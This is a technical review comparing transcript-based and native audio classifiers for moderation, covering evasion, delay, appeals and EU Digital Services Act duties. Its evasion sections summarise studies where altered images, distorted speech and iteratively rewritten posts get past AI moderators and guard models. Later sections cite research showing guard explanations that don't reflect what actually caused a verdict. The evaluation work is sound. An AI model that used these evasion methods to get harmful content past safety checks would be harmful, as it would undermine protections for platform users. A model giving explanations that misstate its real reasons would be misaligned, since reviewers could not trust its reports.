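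The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes several defences for speech recognisers. An operator can clean the recording before transcribing it, compare the transcript of the whole recording with transcripts of its parts, or run several recognisers and look for disagreement. But recognisers also disagree about unfamiliar accents, so treating disagreement as a sign of tampering could penalise speakers whom the recognisers already transcribe badly. The survey also warns that someone who tampers with a recogniser's training could plant hidden behaviour in it, and reports no dedicated defence against this.

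The mismatch between a transcript and what a listener hears matters most when a transcript check protects a voice assistant that processes the sound directly. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) tested Qwen2, an audio-language model, on recordings with alterations tuned against a different model, the recogniser wav2vec 2.0. Qwen2's comprehension hardly changed, which suggests that alterations tuned against one model may have little effect on another. This helps an operator whose recogniser is private. But if an alteration fooled the recogniser and the assistant still understood the request, the check would be judging different words from the ones the assistant acts on.

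### Commercial image services

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues at the universities of Luxembourg and Padua completed a test of image moderation that sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's moderation model, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They altered images in seven simple ways that require no knowledge of the service, and counted how often an image the service had flagged passed after it was altered.

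The comparison of all three services used 1,000 sexual images. Three of the alterations had no adjustable strength. They reversed 44 percent of the unsafe verdicts in one combination of service and alteration, and between 0.8 and about 8 percent in the other eight.

The other four alterations were adjustable, so Alecci and colleagues limited how much they could change the image, because an unrecognisable image would pass without proving anything. Under one such limit, a single type of alteration reversed 30 to 46 percent of verdicts, depending on the service.

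They then tested OpenAI's model on other material. The fixed alterations reversed 16 to 35 percent of its flags on images from UnsafeBench and 14 to 21 percent on the Hateful Memes collection. Within UnsafeBench, flags for self-harm, the category that includes the bridge meme, were the easiest to reverse, followed by those for sexual content and violence.

The results for sexual images are the most convincing. Alecci and colleagues started from each service's own first verdict, so some of the reversed flags may have been wrong from the start. This is unlikely to matter much for the sexual images, since every service initially flagged at least 91 percent of them. It could matter more for the memes, because OpenAI's model flagged few of them and doesn't check images for hate. The ranking of the services is also uncertain, because two of them don't return a simple safe or unsafe verdict and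 the researchers had to choose a cut-off.

An alteration that rarely gets past a classifier can still succeed eventually, because an evader can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts would pass 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Attempts on the same image aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why limiting repeated uploads can matter as much as the choice of classifier.

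Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing older classifiers with services built on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) doesn't by itself create a reliable security boundary. They recommend layered checks, with human review for uncertain or high-risk cases. Their results support that advice but don't show that captioning resists evasion better than direct classification, because the study didn't include a caption pipeline. A captioner would also receive the same altered pixels.

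Disguised lettering is a problem for both designs. *Omni-UBench*, by Wang and colleagues, tested fifteen models, which caught an average of 78 percent of harmful requests written plainly in images, but only 43 percent in a set that also disguised the text. They caught slightly fewer, an average of 41 percent, of disguised requests given to them as ordinary text. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in interpreting the disguise, and accurate OCR would pass the disguised text on to the text classifier. Results varied widely between models, and some caught nearly everything in these sets while others caught nothing.

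*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with full access to a guard model can also make it flag harmless images, with success rates of 78 to 84 percent. These false alarms block legitimate requests and may lead frustrated users to turn the check off.

### Altered speech

*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two designs. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the correct answer, then checks whether the software's answer stays the same. The researchers studied about 2,000 clips from social media and video sites to learn how people try to evade moderation. They then applied 14 kinds of alteration to synthetic speech containing abuse, sexual content or spam. Three annotators judged a sample of the altered clips clearly toxic, with an average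 score of 4.91 out of 5.

Five commercial services missed an average of 16.7 to 51.1 percent of the altered clips. Wang, Wu and colleagues infer from the services' output that most transcribe the speech first, though the companies don't publish their designs. The researchers also tested an open research model, apparently Roblox's voice classifier, since they later retrained that model. The paper gives the model's average failure rate as 45.7 percent in one place and 49.3 percent in another.

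Two of the commercial services, both probably pipelines, worked in English like the research model. They missed 18.3 and 38.6 percent and so held up better than the native classifier, but the design may not be the reason. The commercial services may have had extra defences, and Roblox trained its classifier on real voice chat, which could put it at a disadvantage on synthetic speech. The two services also differed from each other by about 20 points, so differences between products could easily explain the native model's lower score.

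Ordinary noise also seems to favour pipelines. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, a Whisper pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy on tasks that depend only on the words when background chatter was as loud as the speaker. The audio-language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Gemini was 2 points more accurate than the pipeline at judging film reviews in quiet conditions, but 5.6 points less accurate in the noise. Whisper's varied training data probably helped. This result is weak evidence about deliberate evasion, because chatter doesn't adapt to the system.

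*Omni-UBench* tests fifteen models on deliberately distorted speech, but it does not test any pipelines. The models caught an average of 60 percent of the harmful requests in that set, compared with 81 to 92 percent in three other audio sets. Distortion may explain only part of the drop, because the distorted requests also used wording designed to get around safety training.

### Training on altered examples

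Wang, Wu and colleagues retrained Roblox's classifier on altered examples and tested it on 12 kinds of alteration. Averaged equally across the 12 kinds, the share of insulting clips it missed fell from about 50 to 7 percent, and the share of sexual clips it missed fell from about 63 to 7 percent. The share of harmless clips it wrongly flagged rose from about 1 to 3 percent.

The paper describes the retrained model as never deceived, but in its own results the model still missed 40 percent of insults under one alteration. The improvement in resisting evasion is also smaller than it looks. Before retraining, the model missed 20 percent of insults and 35 percent of sexual clips even under the mildest alterations, so it would probably have missed many of those clips unaltered. The training and test clips also had the same kinds of alteration, so the model may do much worse when evaders invent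 a new one.

Wang and colleagues trained three general models as guards on other examples from *Omni-UBench*. Recall on the distorted speech rose sharply, but the effect on false alarms varied. The last two columns give the share of recordings that each model flagged after the researchers replaced the sound with silence:

| Model | Distorted speech caught before (%) | Caught after (%) | Silence flagged before (%) | Silence flagged after (%) |
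|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 42 | 83 | 0 | 1 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 26 | 73 | 0 | 96 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2 | 85 | 41 | 18 |

MiniCPM-o still passed 99 percent of ordinary harmless recordings after training, so a standard test of false positives would not have shown that it had started flagging silence. A guard called MultiGuard caught all of the distorted speech but also flagged 84 percent of the silent recordings, so its perfect recall is much less impressive.

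### Evaders who respond to the verdict

The tests so far mostly used fixed alterations. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the evader learns from each attempt. It used 5,002 Chinese posts that had passed real platforms' moderation before users reported them. Seven leading language models, acting as text moderators, missed an average of 38.4 percent of these posts. Another language model then rewrote the posts over twelve rounds, adjusting its approach based on the moderators' responses. By the end, an average of 80.3 percent passed moderation and still conveyed the harmful meaning, according to a language model acting as judge.

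People who checked a sample of the rewrites agreed with 84 percent of those positive judgements. The true share could be as low as 67 percent (0.803 × 0.838), which is still far above 38.4 percent. It could also be higher, because people recognised harm in many rewrites that the judging model had rejected. The test probably also exaggerates the danger because the rewriting model received the moderators' reasons as well as their verdicts, and a platform can tell users much less.

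These results apply directly to pipelines, whose last stage is a text classifier. They also matter for native classifiers, which have to interpret the same coded language when someone speaks it. But Jian and colleagues tested only text, and some disguises would disappear if someone read the post aloud.

Replacing the moderator gave only partial protection. Rewrites tuned to evade one model got past it 72 to 77 percent of the time, and still got past a different model 49 to 55 percent of the time. Ordinary training on labelled posts made little difference. It reduced one small model's failure rate from 92.2 to 89.1 percent, while two others became slightly worse.

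The rate at which attacks succeed depends on the attacker's tools as well as the moderator. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, one rewriting model succeeded 73 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A third succeeded only 12 percent of the time, largely because it refused the task or produced harmless text. Two designs therefore can't be ranked from tests that used different attackers.

Attackers also succeed more often when they have access to the model's internals. Wang, Wu and colleagues had full access to research models for English and Chinese audio, and their tuned alterations evaded the models 79 to 91 percent of the time. Two methods limited to submitting clips and observing the output succeeded 11 to 35 percent of the time, averaging 10 to 25 queries per clip. Keeping a model private therefore helps, but Roblox's classifier and Whisper are both openly available, so either design can include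 components that attackers can study closely.

### AudioGuard and the merging rule

A combined design's resistance to evasion depends on how it combines the results of its two paths. Suppose an evader gets past the text path in 50 percent of attempts and the sound path in 40 percent, independently. If the system flags a clip when either path does, the evader must get past both, and succeeds 0.50 × 0.40 = 20 percent of the time. If the system requires a positive result from both paths, as AudioGuard's rule about children's voices does, the evader needs to get past only one, and succeeds 1 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 70 percent of the time.

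The first rule protects less well when the two paths' errors are correlated, and an evader can cause such errors by finding an alteration that misleads both paths. This may be easier if both use the same encoder, such as Whisper's.

Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard scored 0.953 on AdvWave, a set of adversarial recordings, compared with 0.900 for Gemini 3 and 0.918 for GPT-Audio. This result is weak evidence of how well AudioGuard resists evasion, because the recordings were designed to make audio-language models comply with harmful requests and nobody tuned them to get past AudioGuard. A recording can manipulate an assistant and still be easy for a safety classifier to recognize as harmful.

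On content alone, AudioGuard's text path and Gemini 3 both scored 1.000 on AdvWave, and GPT-Audio scored 0.988, so AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 in the joint score must come from the other half, the sound label. For sets that don't identify the speaker, Kang and colleagues treated "unknown speaker" as the correct answer, so another model could lose points by guessing who was speaking. The inconsistency in AudioGuard's published joint scores also affects AdvWave, where Audio Flamingo 3 has a joint score of 0.780 but a content score of only 0.322.

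Kang and colleagues also mixed background noise into the speech part of their own benchmark. AudioGuard's score fell from 0.832 to 0.793, while Gemini 3's barely changed, from 0.357 to 0.355. AudioGuard kept a large lead because its score without noise was so much higher. This noise wasn't designed to mislead AudioGuard either.

### An equal test of both designs

No published evaluation appears to attack a pipeline and a native classifier with equal effort. Researchers could run one by training both designs, and a combination of them, on the same labelled clips and setting all three to the same false positive rate. They would then tune a separate attack against each complete system, with the same number of attempts, computing budget and knowledge of the system. The attack on the pipeline would have to target the recogniser and text classifier together, since attacking only one would make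 the pipeline look safer than it is.

The test should include evaders who know nothing about the system, evaders who learn only whether each attempt passed, and evaders who have the model itself. An attempt should count as a success only if listeners who haven't heard the original still recognise the harm. If the system protects an assistant, the attempt should count only if the assistant also still understands the request.

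Researchers should report how much harm each system still catches, as well as how often the evader succeeds. If R₀ is recall before the attack and A(b) is the share of caught clips that get through after b attempts, recall under attack is

R(b) = R₀ × (1 − A(b))

In a hypothetical example, a pipeline catches 80 percent of harmful clips without evasion and loses 40 percent of those catches under attack, while a native classifier catches 60 percent and loses 25 percent of those. The pipeline still catches more of the harmful clips under attack (48 percent, compared with 45 percent), even though it loses a larger share of its original catches.

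The researchers should apply the same alterations to harmless clips, because ordinary users also have noisy microphones and use voice effects. They should also keep some kinds of alteration out of the training data, to test whether a defence works against new ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between evasion rates of 40 and 50 percent, they would need about 400 clips that were initially caught, for each design at each level of knowledge.

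## Delay and computing cost

The time between a harmful remark and a verdict on it has three main parts:

delay = waiting for enough audio + computing + queueing

Sending the recording over a network can add to the delay. Comparisons of the two designs usually report computing time, but in voice chat the wait for enough audio to classify is often longer.

Suppose a system cuts speech into ten-second windows and classifies each window once it is complete. A threat may end at any point in the window, so on average the system waits another five seconds before it starts computing. The small classifier that Roblox described in 2024 then needs half a second, at 50 milliseconds per second of sound. AudioGuard, which includes transcription, took 1.42 seconds per clip in tests by Kang and colleagues. If it takes that long whatever the window's length, the totals are:

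| System and window | Average wait for the window to end (s) | Computing (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox's small classifier, ten seconds | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| AudioGuard, ten seconds | 5.0 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| AudioGuard, four seconds | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Switching to the faster model saves 0.9 seconds and shortening the window saves three, but a shorter window gives the classifier less context. Someone speaking slowly might take five seconds to say "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", and a four-second window would split the threat. Short windows can also require more computation. The classifier built by Ranjan and colleagues pads every clip to 30 seconds, so four seconds of speech takes as much computation as ten.

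Overlapping windows keep the context. If a new ten-second window starts every second, the average wait falls to half a second, but the classifier processes each second of speech ten times. One copy of Roblox's small classifier could then handle two speakers in real time instead of 20.

Queueing depends on how busy the hardware is. If clips arrive at random at a single processor that needs S seconds for each and is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait in the queue is

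ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

If a model takes 0.5 seconds to process each clip and its processor is busy 45 percent of the time, clips wait about 0.2 seconds. A model that takes twice as long would keep the same processor busy 90 percent of the time and raise the wait to 4.5 seconds. Sharing one queue among many processors shortens these waits considerably, but a platform still needs spare capacity for its busiest hours.

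### How much delay each kind of check tolerates

| When the check runs | What it can still prevent | Delay it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Anyone receiving the item | Up to about half a second, or a few seconds for suspicious items |
| Before a voice assistant replies | The user hearing a harmful reply | A few hundred milliseconds at most |
| During a conversation between people | Further abuse | Several seconds, up to about 15 |
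| After upload | Further spread | Minutes |

Text can be checked quickly enough to meet the strictest of these limits. Roblox (2025) reports that its filters block text within milliseconds, before other players receive it. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a slower system at the delivery company DoorDash, which holds messages between customers and couriers until they are checked. Most checks take less than 300 milliseconds, but the few messages that look unsafe take up to three seconds. Checking an image adds about 500 milliseconds. A recorded voice message could probably be held as long, because the recipient doesn't know when the sender finished speaking.

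Platforms can't hold back live speech in the same way, because people usually reply to each other within 200 milliseconds. Roblox instead moderates voice chat within 15 seconds and shows the speaker a warning. DoorDash analyses phone calls as they happen and can end an unsafe one. Saving a second of computing time makes little difference to a warning, but it could matter when a call is escalating quickly.

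An assistant can delay its reply only briefly for a safety check. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets a target of about one second between the end of the user's speech and the first sound of the answer. It allows 150 to 300 milliseconds for detecting the end of the turn and transcribing it, about 500 for the language model and 100 to 200 for speech synthesis. That leaves at most 250 milliseconds for a safety check, and possibly none.

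Delay matters less after an upload. Stream's audio checks can take minutes, and Roblox reports a median of ten minutes to act on a notice of illegal content. For most moderation at this stage, computing cost is a better reason than delay to choose one design over the other.

### Whether skipping transcription saves time

Ranjan and colleagues argue that running a recogniser and then a text classifier doubles the computing time. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, their native classifier gave a verdict in 45 to 60 milliseconds. Producing a transcript as well took 180 to 220 milliseconds, and they give 250 to 320 milliseconds for a pipeline with a separate text classifier. The native classifier is thus faster than the pipeline by a fifth of a second or slightly more. That difference could be most of the time an assistant has to respond, but it is small compared with the eight-second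 average length of their clips.

The comparison by Kang and colleagues gives no consistent advantage to systems without a transcript:

| System | Uses a transcript? | Seconds per clip | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | No | 0.82 | Not specified |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | No | 1.04 | Not specified |
| AudioGuard | Yes | 1.42 | Local Nvidia A6000 |
| Qwen3-Omni | No | 1.83 | Not specified |
| GPT-Audio | No | 2.54 | Remote service |
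| Gemini 3 | No | 3.25 | Remote service |

The times for GPT-Audio and Gemini 3 include network travel to and from the provider, so they don't measure computing time alone. AudioGuard's two paths run in parallel, so its delay is that of the slower path plus the time to apply the rules. Adding a sound detector in parallel to a pipeline may therefore not increase the delay, though it still requires more computation.

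*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* reports a fairer test, though for interpreting home-assistant commands rather than for safety. It ran both designs on the same A100 graphics processor with language models of the same size. The speech models took 1.07 and 0.88 seconds per command, 18 to 20 percent less than the 1.30 and 1.11 seconds for Whisper followed by a text model. Both designs spent part of that time writing a structured answer. A safety verdict can be a single word, so transcription would probably take up a larger share of a moderation pipeline's time.

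The gap is much wider for long recordings. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) measured the time before a model produced the first piece of its answer. The pipeline used a small version of Whisper and the same language model as the audio system:

| Language model | Recording | From audio (s) | From a transcript (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 30 seconds | 0.05 | 1.07 |
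| Qwen 3B | 5 minutes | 0.50 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 30B | 30 seconds | 1.71 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 30B | 10 minutes | 1.97 | 30.8 |

The audio system saved time by discarding much of its input, which lost some accuracy, but this saving explains little of the difference in delay. Keeping all the input would have added only about 0.09 seconds for the smaller model on the five-minute recording. The pipeline was slower mainly because it transcribed the entire recording before the language model started. An operator could split a long upload into pieces and transcribe them in parallel, which would shorten the delay without reducing the total computation.

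### Transcribing while people speak

Streaming speech recognition transcribes while the person is talking, so only the last few words are left to transcribe when the speaker stops. In a live conversation, this removes most of the delay that occurred with the long recordings.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) measured transcription delay in voice agents that negotiate freight rates. Software played the same recorded lines to two chained systems and to GPT-Live, and timed the answers from the listener's side. In the chained systems, the final transcript was ready about 0.23 seconds after the speech ended. In at least 99.3 percent of responses, it was ready before the system decided that the caller's turn was over, so transcription added almost no wait.

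The median wait for an answer was 2.62 seconds with a chain built on the Pipecat framework and 2.44 seconds with GPT-Live, a difference that could be due to chance. A second chain, built on LiveKit with the same recogniser and language model, took 3.09 seconds. Nearly all of its extra delay came from sending audio to a server and back, whereas the Pipecat chain ran on the same computer as the test software. Where the components run can therefore affect delay more than whether they use a transcript. The frameworks' own timings left out most of the time spent sending audio and understated the listener's wait by 9 and 22 percent, so operators should be careful with delays that vendors report.

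Popoca Moran and colleagues didn't include a safety check, but their timings suggest that there would be time for a text check. LiveKit usually took 578 milliseconds to detect that the caller had finished, about 340 milliseconds longer than the recogniser needed. The text guard in *SentGuard* (2026) averaged 36 milliseconds per check, so it could normally finish in that gap.

GPT-Live returned the text of the caller's last word a median of 1.08 seconds after the speech ended. The listener heard the answer roughly 1.4 seconds after that. Software between the model and the listener could check the words in that time, even though the model doesn't need the transcript.

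Streaming also reduces the wait for a complete window. A text classifier can check the transcript every few words, so it might flag a slur spoken in the third second of a ten-second remark before the fourth second ends. But the recogniser may revise its latest words, so an operator might wait for a stable transcript before ending a call.

The same overlap works for an assistant's replies. If a guard checks a reply in M pieces and takes D seconds for each, making the assistant stop for every check adds M × D. If the assistant continues writing during the checks, the added delay falls to

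(M − 1) × max(0, D − g) + D

where g is the time the assistant needs to write one piece. In the example from *SentGuard*, a reply has 16 pieces and each check takes 36 milliseconds. Stopping every time adds 576 milliseconds, but checking alongside the writing adds only 36 as long as each piece takes at least that long to write. Guards in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) needed just 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision and kept pace with the models they were checking, so no backlog built up.

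### When the transcript already exists

If a product already transcribes speech for another purpose, moderation adds only the computation for the text classifier. Chained voice agents are the clearest example, since their language model needs the transcript. *Speech-to-text audio transcription* describes another example, a paid option in Unity's Vivox voice chat service that helps game developers meet American accessibility rules. Each transcribed message includes its speaker, language and time, which a moderation system also needs.

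The saving applies only to speech that the product would have transcribed anyway. Unity lets developers enable transcription for individual users, so a game that transcribes only a few players would have to pay more to moderate everyone. Reusing a transcript may not remove the delay either, because a gateway such as LiteLLM's still makes the assistant wait for the check.

Transcripts also shorten the input to a language model. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, the same passage took up 1,170 units of input as speech and 318 as text in the larger Qwen model, and 2,250 as speech in the smaller one. An operator that runs several language-model checks on each recording could therefore offset part of the computation needed to transcribe it once.

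### Processing all of a platform's voice chat

Small native classifiers have their clearest advantage on platforms that don't otherwise need transcripts. Roblox reported 1.1 million hours of voice communication a day in 2025, equivalent to about 46,000 people speaking around the clock. To process that audio, it would need roughly 2,300 copies of its distilled 2024 classifier running continuously. The first version, about half as fast, would have needed about 4,700. The distilled model therefore halves the hardware needed, although it shortens the delay for a 15-second clip by less than a second.

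Roblox also made the classifier more than 25 percent faster by storing parts of the network at lower numerical precision, and more than 40 percent faster by simplifying how it extracts features from sound. The classifier runs on ordinary processors rather than graphics processors. The Whisper pipeline with the smaller Qwen model processed audio at about the same rate, roughly 20 times real time, but on a far more powerful Nvidia GH200. The GH200 would process audio faster if it handled many clips together, so the comparison overstates the computing power the pipeline needs.

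These estimates don't reflect Roblox's current computing costs. Peak traffic rose from over 2,000 requests per second in 2024 to 10,000 in 2026. Roblox says its internal system also grew from 94.6 million to 320 million parameters, so its computing needs have probably grown faster than its traffic.

### Using the slow model only when necessary

A system can run a cheap model on everything and an expensive one only on doubtful items. If the cheap stage takes t₁, the full process takes t₂ and a share p of items needs it, the average delay is

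(1 − p) × t₁ + p × t₂

On an RTX 4090, KidsNanny, the image system built by Panchal and colleagues, takes 11.7 milliseconds for its visual stage and 120 for the full pipeline. If one image in five needs the text stage, the average time per image is 0.8 × 11.7 + 0.2 × 120, or about 33 milliseconds. The vision-language guards ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard take 1,136 and 4,138 milliseconds on the same GPU.

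The one-in-five share is only an example. KidsNanny's visual stage flagged 741 of the 1,054 test images, so at least 70 percent would have needed the text stage, and the average time would have been about 88 milliseconds or more. The text stage also runs when an image contains lettering, but Panchal and colleagues list OCR as part of that stage. If the system has to run OCR on every image to find the lettering, a "clear" image takes longer than 11.7 milliseconds.

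Four small image classifiers in the same tests as KidsNanny took 7 to 35 milliseconds without any text stage. Native systems were both the fastest and the slowest, and model size probably explains much of the range. KidsNanny's speed therefore doesn't show that converting images to text is faster than classifying pixels.

Pereira says DoorDash handles 99.8 percent of text messages with its small internal model and sends the rest to a large language model. QCon AI's *After It Works* describes a newer DoorDash platform that applies the same approach to text, images and voice, and keeps about 90 percent of content from reaching the expensive model.

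A voice platform could use a native classifier to decide which clips to transcribe. At the threshold Roblox published for the second version of its classifier, the classifier would flag 269 of every 10,000 clips, based on the English figures. Transcribing only those would avoid about 97 percent of the transcription work, and a text classifier might clear some of the 97 harmless clips among them. The text classifier would never receive the 123 harmful clips that the native classifier missed. Lowering the native classifier's threshold would catch some of those, but it would also add many more harmless clips to transcribe.

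## Records, explanations and appeals

OpenAI recommends chained voice systems to developers who want to inspect the text between stages. That is one kind of auditability, but someone who disputes a moderation decision may need any of four things:

- a record that a reviewer can read
- a reason tied to a rule
- a way to find which component made the mistake
- the ability to rerun the decision

### Following one suspension

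Suppose a system flags a player in a farming game for saying "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", and the platform suspends her for a week. She appeals. She was teasing a teammate called Lee about his crops, she says, and her last words were "your farm, Lee". (The case and its scores are invented.)

If the platform runs a pipeline, the reviewer opens a file with the transcript, a threat score of 0.91 and the threshold of 0.80. The reviewer can read it in seconds, search the rest of the evening's conversation for other threats, and quote the flagged sentence in the reply. But even a perfect transcript would omit her laughter, and this one also contains the error she is complaining about, so a reviewer who only reads it will probably uphold the suspension.

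If the platform kept the recording, the reviewer can play it, hear "farm, Lee", correct the transcript and run the text classifier again. If the score drops to 0.05, the recogniser caused the mistake. If it stays above 0.80, the text classifier would have flagged her joke about crops even with a correct transcript.

With a native classifier, the file might hold only a time and a score of 0.87 for threats, so the reviewer can't judge the appeal without the recording. By listening to it, the reviewer can tell that the verdict was wrong, but not why. The encoder may have confused "farm, Lee" with "family", or the classifier may have reacted to her laugh or to a noise in the room. An engineer could have a speech synthesiser read her words in a flat voice and compare the scores. That test is less conclusive than correcting a transcript, because a synthetic voice changes the speaker, the microphone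 and the background as well as the tone.

A combined design gives the reviewer more information. For example, if the transcript scores 0.91 for threats but a separate detector scores the voice at 0.12 for menace, the disagreement is a good reason to play the clip.

| | Pipeline | Native classifier | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable record | Transcript, which may be wrong | None without the recording | Transcript and sound scores |
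| Reason tied to a rule | Category and the words | Category | Category, words and sound cue |
| Finding the fault | Correct the transcript and rerun the text stage | Compare altered recordings | Check each path separately |
| Rerunning the decision | Text stage from the transcript, the rest from the recording | Recording or saved vectors | Recording |

Rerunning a decision also requires the same model versions, thresholds and settings. A platform that uses an outside service may not have them. OpenAI, for example, keeps upgrading its moderation model. Guards that write out their reasoning add some randomness. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, had a text guard rewrite its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, which changed the outcome for 5.08 percent of inputs. At that rate, rerunning 10,000 decisions would change about 500 of them with no new evidence.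 The share could be higher for appeals, which probably include more borderline cases than Na's test sets did. A platform that saves the original output at least has a record of what the guard wrote at the time.

### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

An explanation can fit the rule without being the reason the system flagged the clip. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, tests for this by inserting reasoning that points to a different conclusion and letting the model continue. It counts the model as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agree both with and without the insertion, and the inserted reasoning has an effect.

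AudioGuard's named rules pass the most demanding version of this test, but only for the last step. A rule fires exactly when its scores reach their thresholds, so a log of the rule and the scores gives the true cause of the block and, as Kang and colleagues point out, lets an operator trace each decision to the cues that triggered it. The log doesn't explain the scores themselves. In the farming case, it would correctly record that the threat score passed 0.80, but the reviewer would still have to discover that the recogniser had transcribed a reference to a farm as a reference to a family.

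ToxiAlert predicts whether the words or the voice made a clip toxic, which is what the reviewer would like to know. But its source head makes that prediction, and nothing forces this head to rely on the same evidence as the one that chooses the category of harm. The source head could attribute the harm to the voice when the category head had reacted to the word "family". The prediction can also be wrong. Ba and colleagues report that ToxiAlert got both labels right on 80.2 percent of clips, so a platform that copied the source label into its replies would give some users a false reason.

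OmniGuard's written critiques are the easiest for a user to understand but the hardest to trust as a record of what caused a verdict. The model learned to write them from other models that were given the correct label and told to justify it. Zhu and colleagues describe the critique as an intermediate step in the decision, but they list it last, after the verdict and the categories. If the model writes them in that order, the critique can't have influenced the verdict. Training on critiques may still improve accuracy, since it raised average F1 on audio to 65.8, from 63.7 for a version trained on labels alone. But the main experiments measure whether the verdicts are right and don't test whether the critiques describe what caused them.

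Studies of text guards give good reason to be cautious about their written explanations. Na trained the same Llama model with and without written reasoning, and the average F1 was nearly the same (81.35 with reasoning, 81.42 without). Na also used a reasoning guard's internal state to estimate its confidence that an item was harmful. That confidence was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and just before the verdict, so the reasoning seems to justify a verdict the guard had already reached.

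The explanation may not even agree with the verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found guards that identified a harmful request in their reasoning and then passed it, and others that described a request as harmless and then blocked it. They score each explanation as

S = λ S_policy + (1 − λ) S_verdict

where S_policy measures how well the explanation applies the written policy, S_verdict measures whether the verdict follows from it, and λ sets the balance. Test items with lower scores also had less accurate verdicts. A platform could use such a score to send contradictory cases to a person. A high score wouldn't prove that the explanation was the cause, because a guard that decides first can still write a consistent justification.

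With audio, an explanation may also describe sounds that aren't in the recording. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni (the model that OmniGuard builds on) to reason step by step about recordings. They then replaced the recordings with silence and had another model rate how closely the new reasoning matched the old, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On one set of expert questions, Flamingo still scored 3.65 and Qwen 3.39, although Qwen often reported that it could hear nothing. Some of the similarity may be because the written questions stayed the same.

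When Mousavi and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it, the answers often changed. The reasoning therefore influenced the answers, unlike in Na's text guard, but it wasn't reliably based on the audio. The models were answering general questions about audio, not making moderation decisions. Still, if a critique includes the claim that the player "spoke in a menacing tone", the reviewer should play the clip before repeating that claim to her.

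*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes the same weakness more broadly. Models can change an answer because someone reordered the options, then write a logical justification that doesn't mention the reordering. The survey also cites models that corrected a mistake internally but not in their written reasoning.

Na suggests saving computation by having a simple classifier make the decision and having the platform generate an explanation only when someone asks for one. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a text guard, LR-Guard, that works roughly this way. It flags the words that make a prompt unsafe and can reconstruct its reasoning later. The reconstructions closely resemble the reasoning of the guard used to train it, with a similarity in meaning of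 0.83 to 0.89, but this doesn't show that they describe LR-Guard's own decision.

A reviewer handling an appeal can learn more by editing the input and rescoring it than by asking the model to explain its decision. If replacing "family" with "farm, Lee" lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.05, the reviewer knows the word affected the score, regardless of the model's explanation. Pipelines have an advantage here because anyone can edit a word in a transcript without changing anything else.

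### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services moderate what users post. According to the final text from the Council of the EU, a hosting service that suspends an account for breaking its rules must send the user a statement of reasons. Article 17 requires the statement to cover, among other things:

- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
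- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision
- the rule in question and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible and must let the user appeal effectively. A bare threat score of 0.87 would hardly meet that standard. The article doesn't require a transcript or an account of how the model works, so a platform with a native classifier could give the time of the remark, let the player listen to it and explain which rule it broke. A platform with a pipeline could quote the transcript, but if tone decided the case, the quote would leave out a fact the decision relied on.

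Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which can't be left entirely to software. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user go to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. That body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes. A player who complains near the end of the six months could still be disputing the suspension a year after it began. Neither article requires platforms to keep the recording, but a platform that deletes it after 30 days will have no audio to check during most of the complaint period.

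Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules unless their platforms are very large. The rules apply to services that share users' material with the public, so they are more likely to cover an open voice channel than a private call.

The DSA also requires yearly public reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has required platforms to collect data in a common format since July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026.

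The first results are hard to use. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of eight large platforms. These are some of the figures that the platforms gave for their own systems:

| Platform | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 |
| Snapchat | 84.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
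| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |

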